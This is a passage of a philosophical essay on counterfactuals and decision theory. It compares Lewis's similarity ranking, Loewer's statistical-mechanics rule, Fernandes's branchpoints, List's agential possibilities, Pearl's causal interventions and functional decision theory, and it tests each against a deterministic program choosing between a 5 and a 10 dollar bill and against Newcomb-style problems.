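Ahmed's argument about Suzie assumes that on Lewis's account the past would have been the same. Lewis wanted this to follow from his ranking of possible worlds, which treats past and future alike. He argued that a small miracle can make a world depart from ours, but making it match ours again takes a huge one, because even a minor event soon leaves many different traces.

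Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that this is false of many everyday events. In his example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. In reverse, the egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and throw it up into its shell. The laws allow this, but only if an enormous number of molecules move in exactly the right way. Shifting a few molecules in the pan would disrupt their neighbours, and the disruption would spread, leaving the egg in the pan.

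If we shift those few molecules in the actual state of the world at 8:05 and work out the past that the laws imply, Gretta never cracked an egg. In the normal direction of time, a rotten slime formed in the pan long ago, then gradually became fresher and warmed up. By 8:05 it looked like an egg that somebody had just cooked. Gretta's memories of cracking it are false, and the light leaving her window carries images of something that never happened.

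This world contains one small miracle and matches ours perfectly from 8:05 onwards. Lewis's ranking therefore gives no reason to prefer a world that matches our past but has a different future. We can no longer conclude that if Gretta hadn't cracked the egg, there would have been no cooked egg at 8:05.

A computer gives off heat irreversibly as it works, so the same reasoning probably applies to A. There would be a world where A never took the 10 dollars, but a small miracle five minutes later makes everything match our world from then on, including A having the 10 dollars. If that world is as close as any other, it isn't true that A would have lacked the 10 dollars if it hadn't taken them.

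Lewis had considered a simpler rule that avoids this problem. It holds the past fixed until shortly before the act, makes the smallest change that produces the act, and then lets the laws run forwards. He rejected it as a general theory because it can't handle "if kangaroos had no tails", which isn't about a particular time, and because it rules out time travel from the start. Neither objection matters when A is choosing between two bills. But the rule works because Lewis built the difference between past and future into it. Some philosophers look for a physical basis for that difference in statistical mechanics, which assigns probabilities to the many microstates that fit a coarse description of the world.

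## Alternatives left open by a coarse description

Under deterministic laws, an exact physical state has only one future, but a macrostate can have several because the exact states compatible with it may develop differently. Two coin tosses can look identical and still differ slightly in speed and position, so that one lands heads and the other tails. If "the present" means the macrostate, both results are possible futures of the present, and neither breaks a law. Several philosophers have tried to explain an agent's alternatives in the same way.

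### Probabilities conditional on a decision

Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, adds two assumptions to deterministic laws of motion. The first, the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy, one that relatively few microstates share. The second is that probability is spread evenly over those microstates. Together with the laws, these assumptions give every statement about the world's physical history a probability, both on its own and conditional on other statements. Loewer builds on David Albert's work on statistical mechanics, though Albert has not committed himself to the rule for counterfactuals that Loewer bases on it.

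Without the Past Hypothesis, the probabilities would give absurd results about the past. Most microstates compatible with an ice cube in warm water lead to a melted cube, but most of them also come from histories in which the cube formed spontaneously from lukewarm water. The Past Hypothesis makes such a past very improbable by requiring every history to begin with low entropy. It also counts against Elga's world in which an egg forms out of rotten slime, because that world starts with high entropy. Loewer suspects that a few freak histories could still meet this requirement, and on Lewis's account a single one similar enough to the actual history could make an ordinary counterfactual false. A few freak histories make almost no difference in a theory based on probability, so Loewer gives up similarity altogether. He takes the same approach in *New Probabilistic Account of Counterfactuals*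 (2023).

Let M be the macrostate of the world when someone decides, D the decision, and B a possible result. Loewer's rule is that "if the person were to decide D, the probability of B would be x" is true when

P(B given M and D) = x.

The rule depends on Loewer's assumption that a decision is a brain event too small to show up in the macrostate. Just before Nixon decides whether to press the button, the macrostate of his brain is compatible with some microstates that lead to a press and others that don't. The difference between them may be tiny, but his nervous system magnifies it into a finger movement, and the missile system magnifies that into a war. We can therefore hold the whole macrostate fixed, including the wiring of the button, and vary only the decision.

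This also explains why decisions seem to affect the future but not the past. The present macrostate contains many records of earlier events, such as footprints and memories, so the probability of those events stays about the same whichever decision we add to M. It contains no comparable records of later events.

The philosopher Paul Horwich complained that Lewis's criteria of similarity were "baroque", and that it was a mystery why anyone would use them. Loewer answers this better than Lewis did, by pointing out that people whose expectations match the statistical probabilities are more likely to get what they want.

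Loewer's rule also gives good results for Ahmed's bets. Every history it covers obeys the laws, so a bet that there are no miracles wins whatever the agent does. In Suzie's case, M doesn't fix the exact state of the world in 10 million BC, so that state can differ between histories. It determines that she lowers her hand in exactly those histories where she lowers it. Under the rule, she should therefore lower her hand and win a dollar. By the same reasoning, the agent in Elga's case about the year 1900 should raise a hand for the million, a conclusion that a causal decision theorist rejects.

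Loewer accepts that the exact past would have been different if someone had decided differently. He denies that this gives anybody control over the past, because control requires knowing which fact about the past goes with which decision, and in ordinary life nobody knows this. Suzie's bet is a difficulty for this reply, because Ahmed describes a fact about the past that she knows varies with what she does with her hand.

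### When the decision is not a small event

Program A's decisions don't fit Loewer's assumption, because A's hardware shrinks small disturbances instead of magnifying them. Whether the rule yields any alternatives for A depends on how coarse the macrostate is. Loewer describes the macrostate by dividing space into small regions and giving average quantities for each, and says that many ways of doing this would work.

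If the regions are small enough to show the charge in each memory cell, M fixes A's code and input, and the probability that the machine takes the 5 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the error rate estimated earlier from data centres. If the regions are much larger, M might give only the average charge across a block of memory. Many programs would fit that description, so M would not settle the output, but in most histories where the machine took the 5, its memory would hold a different program or no working program.

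If we apply the rule to the finer description anyway, it does somewhat better than ordinary conditioning did for the agent that always goes left. M includes the circuits being sound when the agent starts to deliberate, which excludes any visible damage from before then. But the rule still averages over every fault that could occur during the deliberation, including the harmful ones.

The rule also leads to a bad choice in the bet on whether A's output matches its code. If the code returns "a", M contains that fact, so the machine can print "b" only through a hardware error. The rule therefore implies that bet b would pay 11 dollars, more than the 10 A gets from bet a. Loewer's histories contain no miracles, but the relevant ones contain hardware errors, which are just as misleading for this bet.

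Loewer's assumption may well be true of people. If microscopic noise in Alice's brain can tip her towards coffee or tea, her macrostate leaves both open.

### Rewinding to a branchpoint

Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, objects that accounts like Loewer's let very surprising things happen just before the act. Suppose Clare met you at a café today, and you wonder what would have happened if she hadn't. If we keep the world as it was until the last moment, Clare has to walk up to the door and then inexplicably swerve past. It is more natural to suppose that she had an earlier mishap, such as slipping in the bath, and that you would soon have got a text explaining her absence.

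Fernandes's method is to rewind the world to a "branchpoint". This is the latest time at which the antecedent (the "if" part of the counterfactual) and its negation were both reasonably probable. The ideal is a probability of 0.5 for each. If the odds were never that even, we use the time when they came closest. If the laws are deterministic, the probabilities are conditional on the whole macroscopic history of the world up to the branchpoint, which Fernandes calls Prior. If A stands here for the antecedent, rather than for our program, and C for the consequent, the probability that C would have happened is

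P(C given A and Prior).

Suppose, for illustration, that at the branchpoint Clare has a 0.5 chance of failing to arrive. A mishap occurs in 90 per cent of the histories where she fails to arrive and in 10 per cent of those where she arrives. So if she had failed to arrive, there would probably have been a mishap. The mishap had a probability of 0.5, and it would have raised the chance of her absence to 0.9. With this method, we have found an earlier event that was reasonably likely and would explain her imagined absence.

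For many choices, the rewind is short. If Hamish is wondering whether to drink some wine, the branchpoint probably falls while he is making up his mind. "If Hamish drank the wine, he would get a headache" is roughly true if a headache is very probable given that he drinks and the macroscopic history up to that moment.

For program A, the rule has to go much further back to reach a time with better odds, because the 5 has almost no chance once the code is in memory and the offer has arrived. This is an advantage over Lewis's ranking, which ranked a hardware fault first because it disturbed the past least.

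How far back the rule goes depends on A's history. Suppose the person making the offer had hesitated between pairing the 5 with a 10 and pairing it with a 1. A would take the 5 if the other bill were a 1, so the branchpoint is the moment of hesitation. So if A had taken the 5, the other bill would have been a 1, and taking the 5 would have been the right choice. This is a good inference about what would have happened earlier, but it doesn't help A compare the 5 with the 10 it has actually been offered.

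If the offer was never in doubt, the rewind may reach back to when somebody wrote the code or, for a program produced by training, chose the training data. In three examples, going back that far gives the answers we want when we are choosing what program to write. In the example with two identical machines and a 20 dollar bonus, a different program would have run on both machines, so each would have taken the 5 and earned 25 dollars. A guard whose code made it steal would never have got the job. In the bet on A's output, a machine that printed "b" would very probably have been running code that returned "b", so bet b would have paid only 1 dollar. Some decision theorists deliberately treat an agent's source code as varying with its policy.

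But many other things could also differ. Perhaps the most likely reason a programmer would write code that prefers the 5 is that forged tens are common in the town. If so, the 10 would probably have been worthless if A had taken the 5. A would still have ended up with 5 dollars, but we would be comparing a 5 in a town where forged tens are common with a 10 in a town where they aren't.

### Evidence and control

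Fernandes offers branchpoint counterfactuals as a way to reason from one fact to another, not as a general guide to action. They also help with decisions when deliberation happens at a branchpoint, as Hamish's does. But some agents respond so reliably to their surroundings that the branchpoint comes before they start to deliberate.

In Fernandes's example, you are an expert fly-swatter who decides to swat whenever there is a fly and never otherwise. You have just seen a fly and decided to swat it. The branchpoint is a moment earlier, when it was uncertain whether a fly would come, so if you had decided not to swat, there would have been no fly. Anyone who learned that you hadn't swatted could correctly infer that there was no fly, but you can't get rid of a fly by deciding not to swat it.

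The same mistake would be dangerous for a delivery robot. Suppose there is a car at a particular crossing half the time. The robot always crosses if the road is clear, and crosses in front of a car only once in a thousand times. It is now waiting for a car to pass. The branchpoint is before the car appeared, and the probability of a car given that the robot crosses is

0.0005 / (0.5 + 0.0005) ≈ 0.001.

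So the branchpoint rule implies that "if the robot had crossed, it would almost certainly have been safe", even though the robot can see the car. The more reliable the robot is, the safer crossing appears. Program A is as reliable as engineers can make it, so it is an extreme case of the fly-swatter.

Fernandes concludes that no single account of counterfactuals can serve for both evidence and control. Evidence requires an imagined history that unfolds as the world normally does, so it must sometimes diverge from the actual one long before the act, whereas control requires that nothing before the act depend on it. Fernandes thinks Lewis, Albert and Loewer ran into problems because they wanted one relation to serve both purposes.

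For control, Fernandes prefers a separate theory based on what agents can use while deliberating. An agent controls an outcome if deciding on that outcome makes it more probable, given the agent's evidence. That evidence includes the agent's own beliefs and desires. If the robot takes into account that it has seen a car, its decision to cross is no longer evidence that the road is clear.

A coarse description works well for agents who know their own minds only roughly, but A's evidence can include its entire source code. If A works out from the code that it will take the 10, conditioning on taking the 5 again means dividing zero by zero. Fernandes says that deliberation may not make sense for someone already certain of the result, but the five-and-ten problem is partly about an agent in that position.

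### Possibility at the level of agents

In *Agential possibilities* (2023), Christian List defends alternatives in a deterministic world without relying on probability. In his toy model, each dot stands for an exact physical state, and lines join the dots into histories. None of the lines fork. List then draws a grid over the picture and counts all the dots in one cell as the same higher-level state. Two histories that share a cell at one time can be in different cells at the next, so the higher-level histories do fork. In the example, three higher-level histories are possible from one starting cell.

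List thinks agents' choices belong to the higher level. A complete physical description of a person may leave only one future, but psychology and economics describe people by their beliefs, goals and options, and many physical states fit each description. An action is possible for an agent if the agent goes on to take it in some history that matches the actual one so far at that level of detail.

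In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List argues that we should take these possibilities seriously because the human sciences can't do without them. He compares a sceptic about choice to someone who denies that unemployment exists because it doesn't appear in quantum mechanics. Suppose one taxi driver takes a passenger to Victoria Station, and another takes the same passenger to King's Cross the next day. We could hardly tell from a record of the drivers' neural states what the two trips have in common. We explain both trips by saying that the drivers understood the request and had a reason to carry it out. According to List, we should believe in whatever our best explanations require, provided it doesn't conflict with the rest of science, and explanations of this kind require agents with options.

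*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) applies the idea to software. A program's deterministic algorithm doesn't rule out alternatives, because its beliefs and goals may leave more options possible than the exact states of its logic gates do. Being predictable doesn't rule them out either. List always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and friends can predict this, but it is still a choice.

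However, List doesn't extend this to every program that picks the best option. We can say that a chess computer chooses when it evaluates every legal move and plays the best one, but we can describe it just as well, and more simply, as a rule that turns each position into the next. List therefore sees no need to call it a choosing agent. Describing a system as choosing has to explain it better than the alternatives do, as it might for a system too complicated to explain in any other way. Program A, which compares two numbers and returns the larger, looks much more like the chess computer than such a system.

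### Gebharter, Galeazzi and Rendsvig against List

Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, argues that the forks in List's picture disappear once we take account of which physical state the world is in. In Gebharter's model, a physical system starts in state 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and stays there. At first, states 1 and 2 correspond to the same state of the agent. Later, state 1 corresponds to one state of the agent and state 2 to another, and we can think of these later states as two actions. Given only the agent's earlier state, the first action has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the second has a probability of 0.625, so the agent seems to have two options.

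But the world is in only one of those physical states. If it is in state 1, that state should have probability 1, and only the first action can follow; if it is in state 2, only the second can. Gebharter concludes that the intermediate probabilities describe somebody's ignorance of the physical state. Such ignorance could explain why an agent *feels* free, but List wants to show that the agent really could do otherwise.

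Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022) argue in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will* that if the actual physical state leads to one action, the agent could take the other only by merging two physical histories, swapping their pasts, or jumping from one history to another. Each of these would change what is physically possible, which List doesn't claim anyone can do. If "possible" instead means only that the agent can't rule the action out, the option is an illusion. They also point out that List's model counts too many actions as possible. For example, physics doesn't stop Galeazzi or Rendsvig from performing Bach's *Goldberg Variations*, but neither is able to.

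List has a general reply to the charge that higher-level forks are "merely epistemic". Events are undetermined at the level of agents if the present agent-level state doesn't settle the later ones. The physical state may settle them, but it isn't part of the definition. List adds that there may be no bottom level of description to treat as the only real one. List and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, is at least coherent. List also rejects the suggestion that options are only what an agent imagines, arguing that decision theorists already distinguish the options people have from the ones they consider.

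Galeazzi and Rendsvig quote the reply about definitions and accept that it is correct about List's model. But they hold that exactly one physical state obtains at any time, and that it fixes the agent-level state. The laws then fix every later state at both levels. Other agent-level histories remain "possible" in List's sense, but none of them can actually come about.

The two sides agree about the structure of the model but disagree about what it takes for a person to be able to act. List's definition is reasonable for many purposes. Even if a fair coin's microstate already settles how it will land, it would be odd to deny that the coin has a chance of landing heads. Galeazzi and Rendsvig say that their criticism doesn't apply when List and Pivato use a similar model to explain chance. But a coin doesn't have to do anything to land heads, whereas List wants alternatives that an agent can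 choose between.

### Whether the program is part of the description

Even if List's account is right about people, it has trouble with program A, because a program is already a coarse description, and A is deterministic at that level whatever its electrons do. List points out that determinism can appear as well as disappear at a higher level, and digital computers are a good example.

We can leave A's output open only by describing the machine more coarsely still, omitting part of its program. "A program that has been offered a 5 and a 10 and is still running" fits both A and a program that always takes the smaller bill, so at that level either bill is possible. If we add that the program wants as much money as it can get, knows that 10 is more than 5 and always acts accordingly, only the 10 remains possible. A full description of A's beliefs, goals and way of choosing settles what it does,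 even if it mentions no code. List accepts that determinism at the level of agency would rule out free will, so on this account A lacks the alternatives that free will requires.

List could reply that an option can be open even when the agent's values determine what it will do. List interprets Martin Luther's supposed remark that he could "do no other" this way. Luther was able to recant, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. In this sense A could take the 5. But this sense of "could" no longer requires a history in which something with A's program and goals takes the 5. It is close to Yudkowsky's "could", a label that a planner puts on its basic actions before it has chosen one.

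List's account also leaves open what would follow from taking the 5. In the coarse description, the histories where the machine takes the 5 contain the program that prefers smaller bills. That program ends up with 5 dollars, as A would. But if the person making the offer has studied the machine's code and rewards programs that prefer smaller bills, those histories will also include the reward, and the description doesn't specify whether to count it.

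List does use counterfactuals in another part of the theory. An agent controls an action only if the action depends on the agent's intention. For example, if List didn't intend to vote "yes", List's arm would stay down. To explain this dependence, List refers to the nearest possible worlds and to the interventionist theory of causation that Judea Pearl and James Woodward defend, on which a cause is something we could change in order to change its effect.

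## Causal interventions and where to make them

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out a precise mathematical form for the interventions that List relies on. With it, we can work out what taking the 5 would lead to without finding a history in which A takes it. But it doesn't specify where to intervene, and for a program that others can copy or predict, a lot of money can depend on that.

### Setting a variable by hand

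One of Pearl's examples, retold in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, is about a slippery pavement. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. We draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Every variable also gets a rule that says how probable its values are, given the values of its direct causes (its "parents"). The probability of a complete set of values is the product of these rules:

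P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ given its parents) × … × P(xₙ given its parents).

To find out what would happen if someone switched the sprinkler on, we cut the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, set the sprinkler to "on", and leave the other rules alone. Pearl writes this as do(sprinkler = on). The sprinkler's factor drops out of the product, and the other factors don't change.

Suppose dry and wet seasons are equally likely. In a dry season the sprinkler is on with probability 0.8 and it rains with probability 0.1. In a wet season the figures are 0.2 and 0.6. Someone who *sees* that the sprinkler is on has evidence that the season is dry, so

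P(rain given on) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.5 = 0.2.

Someone who *turns* the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season, so

P(rain given do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, argues that an agent should choose using P(y given do(x)), the probability of outcome y under an intervention that brings about x, rather than P(y given x). If people used P(y given x), patients would avoid the doctor to make serious illness less likely, and anyone who feared a storm would tamper with the barometer. Causal decision theory's formula for the value of an act x therefore uses P(y given do(x)) as the probability that y would result.

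The expected value calculated by intervening on an act is meant for comparing acts, and it can be a poor forecast. In an example from Arbital, an infection makes people fonder of cats. An agent thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being infected, but should raise that estimate to 20 per cent if it pets a cat. Being healthy is worth 100 and petting the cat is worth 1. Intervening on the act leaves the chance of infection at 10 per cent, so petting scores 91 and not petting scores 90. The agent rightly pets the cat, although people who pet cats get only 81 on average.

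For program A, conditioning on taking the 5 gave 0/0. In a causal model, A's code determines which bill it takes, and the bill determines how much money it has. The intervention do(bill = 5) drops the factor linking the bill to the code rather than dividing by it, so it doesn't matter that this factor is zero. The model keeps the rule that a program that takes the 5 has 5 dollars.

The method also helps the agent that always goes left. Cutting the arrow from damage to path leaves the probability of damage at its ordinary value, q, so the expected payoff on the right is 100(1 − q) − 1,000q. With the error rate estimated earlier for A, this payoff is less than a millionth of a dollar below $100.

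None of this requires a branch in which the variable took the other value. The calculation would work equally well for a program in the Game of Life, which has no branches. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent's hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, and don't treat them as possible worlds that exist whether or not anyone thinks about them. Pearl also says the method has an advantage over Lewis's theory because it doesn't need a ranking of worlds by similarity, which might differ from person to person.

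### Where the arrows come from

The method needs a causal graph, and the same observations can fit more than one. In *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a judge tells a juror to suppose that the defendant took no part in a street brawl. The juror has seen the defendant's gang tattoo and knows that every member of the gang was in the brawl. If gang membership led people to join the brawl, cutting the arrow into "brawl" leaves the defendant in the gang. But if the brawl was an initiation ceremony, supposing that the defendant stayed away also takes him out of the gang. According to the post, most laws of physics work in both directions of time, so they don't determine which way an arrow should point.

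Experiments can often show whether one variable causes another. If we switch the sprinkler on at random and the season doesn't change, the sprinkler isn't a cause of the season. So a causal graph can be right or wrong about the world, but somebody chose its variables.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no basic item called "the agent's action". Someone has to choose a part of the machine and treat its state as the action. This simplification is usually harmless, but it can leave out something important. For example, if an agent might overheat and some choices require more computation than others, a graph that shows each choice as a single variable may omit the heat.

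### The act, the machinery and the algorithm

Even with an accurate graph, we have to decide which variable is the agent's choice. Salamon's *Decision theory* offers three candidates: the act itself, the physical machinery that produces it, and the output of the abstract algorithm that the machinery runs. All three give the same answer in the simplest version of A's problem, but they give different answers when something else in the world depends on the machinery or the algorithm.

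The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor put 1,000,000 dollars in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. She is right 99 per cent of the time, and has already filled the boxes and left.

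Suppose we cut at the act. The act has no effect on what is already in the box, so the probability p that the million is there stays the same. The agent expects 1,000,000p from the closed box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 from both, so it takes both. Since the predictor usually sees this coming, such agents average only

0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

If we intervene on the agent's machinery, the result depends on how the predictor works. If she scanned the agent's circuits before filling the boxes, circuits that lead to taking one box would have led her to put in the million. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars, and taking both has an expected value of 11,000, so the agent takes one box. Intervening on the algorithm's output gives the same figures if she made her prediction by working out what the algorithm returns.

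A dilemma between identical programs distinguishes the last two candidates. Two machines in separate rooms run the same deterministic program on the same input, and each must cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

Let p now be the probability that the other machine cooperates. If we cut at the act, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting looks better whatever p is, so both machines defect and get 1 each. Cutting at the machinery gives the same result, because one machine's circuits have no effect on the other's. Cutting at the algorithm's output changes what both machines do, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1, and both cooperate.

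The timing of a change to the machinery matters too. Soares and Fallenstein note that we should make a machine defect if we can rewrite its code alone after the copying, but make it cooperate if we are writing the code that both machines will run. Cooperating can be better even if the programs don't match perfectly. If the other machine does the same as ours 90 per cent of the time, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting has one of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

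Many causal decision theorists know that intervening on the act leaves agents poorer in these cases and still think it is right. Once the contents of the boxes are fixed, taking both gets the agent 1,000 dollars more than taking one, and they say the predictor is rewarding irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this assumes we should hold the prediction fixed while the act changes, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator adds 6,288 and 1,048 and displays 3,159.

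In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. When they consider taking one box, they suppose that the agent's decision procedure selects one box, and a predictor who is sometimes wrong could have predicted something else. This is a good answer for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, but it is harder to give for two identical programs on working machines.

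Cutting at the act can also make an agent misjudge a bet. Consider the puzzle where Death waits in whichever of two cities the agent decides on. The agent treats Death's location as independent of its decision, so whatever probability it assigns to Death being in Damascus, it calculates at least a one-half chance of survival in the better city. It therefore won't pay even 1 dollar to let a truly random coin choose the city, although the coin is its only real chance of survival.

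### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory cuts at the algorithm's output. An agent that follows it asks which output of its own decision function would lead to the best outcome. Write F for that function, x for what the agent has observed, and V for the value of the outcome. The agent picks the act a with the highest value of

E(V given do(F(x) = a)),

where E stands for the expected value. F(x) is a variable in the agent's model of the world, so the agent can reason about it before knowing its value.

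A calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo will both display 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays *subjunctively depend* on the sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, since buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Levinstein and Soares later restate the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, saying that machines running the same function agree for logical reasons, not causal ones.

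Functional decision theory ignores some correlations that conditional probabilities include. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and usually gives them a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. If smoking is worth 1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth 1,000,000, an agent that uses conditional probabilities refuses to smoke, for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, because the prediction depends on what the agent's function returns and the lesion doesn't.

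Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with an argument about promises. Before the prediction, even a causal decision theorist would make a binding promise to take one box, since the promise would make the million more likely. The same person would see no point in promising not to smoke, because a promise can't remove a lesion. So the two problems differ in a way that matters even to someone who intervenes on the act.

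However, cutting at a mathematical fact goes beyond Pearl's models. Setting the sprinkler to "on" describes something that could happen, but if F(x) is "both boxes", setting it to "one box" contradicts a mathematical truth. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that updates an agent's beliefs on any mathematical sentence, true or false, but they don't know how to define one. They use Pearl's operator instead, and assume someone has already given the agent a graph showing what each mathematical fact affects.

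Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent method for arrows that start at mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory. An experimenter can toss a coin to decide whether to switch on a sprinkler, but not to decide what 6,288 + 1,048 equals. Arbital adds that the probability rules for causal graphs may not work for anything more complicated than the same algorithm running in two places. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, notes that even the theory's proponents admit they lack a satisfactory account of suppositions that a mathematical fact is different.

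### When the hardware may fail

If a cosmic ray can strike the machine, it isn't obvious which algorithm's output the agent should set. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has an exact copy of A's code but can't foresee the ray. If the ray flips only the final output, we can extend the graph easily. A commenter on *Decision theory* suggested drawing an arrow from the abstract algorithm to the machinery and another from the machinery to the act. A third arrow then runs from the ray to the machinery. Setting the algorithm's output changes the prediction and almost always changes the act.

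The case is harder if the ray alters the code before the machine starts to deliberate. The machine then runs a different algorithm, B, but the predictor studied A. In a counterfactual where "this very algorithm", meaning B, returns something else, the prediction shouldn't change, so B should take both boxes. But B may be unable to tell that it isn't A.

One solution is to treat the machinery as a selector whose physical state determines which algorithm controls the act. *Functional Decision Theory* uses a graph like this for the smoking lesion. People with the lesion have different preferences from people without it, so they run different decision functions. The agent doesn't know which function it is running, so it sets the output of one and allows for the chance that the other controls the act.

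In Newcomb's problem, setting A's output to "one box" instead of "both boxes" is worth an extra 979,000 dollars if A is in control. If B is in control, it is worth an extra 980,000 dollars, because the predictor studied A, so the million is more likely to be in the box whatever B does. The small risk of a ray therefore makes almost no difference to what A should do. But the hardware still matters when intervening on the algorithm, because the physical state of the circuits determines which mathematical function is relevant.

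### Whether two machines run the same algorithm

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that physical facts don't determine which algorithm a machine runs. A foreign calculator might display a minus sign exactly when ours wouldn't. If the sign means the same thing in both places, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people there use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, it computes the same sums as ours in a different notation. The calculator is physically the same in both cases. So whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm depends on how we interpret the symbols, and under functional decision theory the right choice may depend on that too.

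The calculators alone are not a serious problem for the theory, because on either reading both displays depend on the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, and the theory needs only that dependence. But MacAskill thinks the same difficulty arises in saying when one process depends on another in this way. Most accounts of computation match physical states to steps in a calculation, which can be done in many ways. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's algorithm, then supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well.

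We could exclude many accidental matches by requiring the same matching rule to work for a wide range of inputs. The two calculators pass this test, since we can type any sum into both and translate one display into the other. A part of the economy that happened to match one run of a program would almost certainly fail it. The test relies on counterfactuals about what the calculators would display if we pressed other keys, but these are ordinary causal counterfactuals that we can check.

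A test for which program a machine runs should work well for digital computers, whose designers have decided which voltages count as 0 and 1, and less well for brains. The argument against quantum branches also needs some such test, because it depends on whether the same program runs in each branch. Anyone who thinks there is never a fact about which program a machine runs will have to reject both that argument and functional decision theory.

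In comments on MacAskill's critique, Demski agrees that this is a serious challenge but thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say whether an organism is suffering. Demski also doubts that causal decision theory is better off, because physics is mathematical too and causal models also have to come from somewhere. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to conclude that it controls both players than to discover that they are causally independent.

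A predictor might not use the agent's algorithm at all. In another of MacAskill's examples, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only the agent's nationality. Functional decision theory would probably treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though people adopted the theory largely to justify taking one. Demski replies that taking both may be right when the prediction is so crude. The prediction could also depend partly on the agent's algorithm. If 10 per cent of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children, an agent who had read it could suppose that this whole group chose differently, but the change might be too small to alter the prediction.

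*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) describes a Newcomb problem that could plausibly arise in the real world. One-boxers often taunt two-boxers by asking, "Why ain'cha rich?" The paper argues that in this version, if the taunt counts against causal decision theory at all, it counts equally against functional decision theory. It builds up to Newcomb's problem in stages, from a lesion that affects the desire to smoke, to a lesion that affects the agent's decision rule, to a prediction that is the same for everyone. Anyone who would smoke in the first case but take one box in the last has to say where the reasoning changes.

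In a similar objection, MacAskill imagines a physical condition that makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in it. Functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes. If a person instead checks for the condition and puts the money in by hand, the theory seems to recommend taking one. We could make that person gradually less sophisticated until they were just another link in a causal chain, and at some point the advice would suddenly switch. Demski replies that every theory which compares expected values switches suddenly when one option overtakes another. That is true, but it doesn't explain why a thinking go-between should matter.

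### Choosing an act and choosing a program

In one of MacAskill's cases, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that burns the agent to death, and taking the right box costs 100 dollars. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. Her note says that she predicted "right" and put the bomb in the left box. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because if the agent's algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have too, and there would be no bomb.

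Demski defends this advice as a policy. Agents that always go left save 100 dollars in nearly every case and die about once in a trillion trillion cases. An agent that sees the bomb and complains is like a gambler who took excellent odds and lost. This is a good reason to write a program that goes left, if we write it before the prediction. It is much less persuasive to someone standing in front of the bomb, for whom the other cases are no longer available.

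MacAskill would separate these questions and give both of them causal answers. Defecting can be the right act in a single dilemma, even though being the sort of person who cooperates is better overall because other people respond to that disposition. We would then intervene on whichever we are judging, the act or the disposition. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) instead compares theories by considering interventions that make a whole population follow a given theory, as education or public policy might. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by that measure is the one it proposes, on which agents maximise expected value according to their subjective causal models.

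Schwarz points out that a designer could also change what the agents want. If each of the two identical programs valued the other's money as much as its own, cooperating would be worth 4 when the other cooperates and 3 when it defects, while defecting would be worth 3 and 2 in those same cases. The agents would then cooperate even if we cut at the act. This helps a designer, but not a program like A that values only its own money.

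Schwarz also worries that a supposition about a mathematical function changes things the agent cannot affect. Suppose someone is deciding whether to have children, knows that doing so would make their own life miserable, and believes that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, this person would probably never have been born. The theory therefore recommends having children to secure the person's own existence, even though nothing they do now could undo their birth.

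Schwarz suggests that agents could avoid supposing mathematical falsehoods by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", which could have been true. If we suppose instead that the function returned something else, we also have to decide what it returns on other inputs, and Schwarz asks whether we may hold those outputs fixed. For A, the question is whether a program that returned "5" when offered a 5 and a 10 would still return "10" when offered a 10 and a 1.

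## Supposing that a fixed computation came out differently

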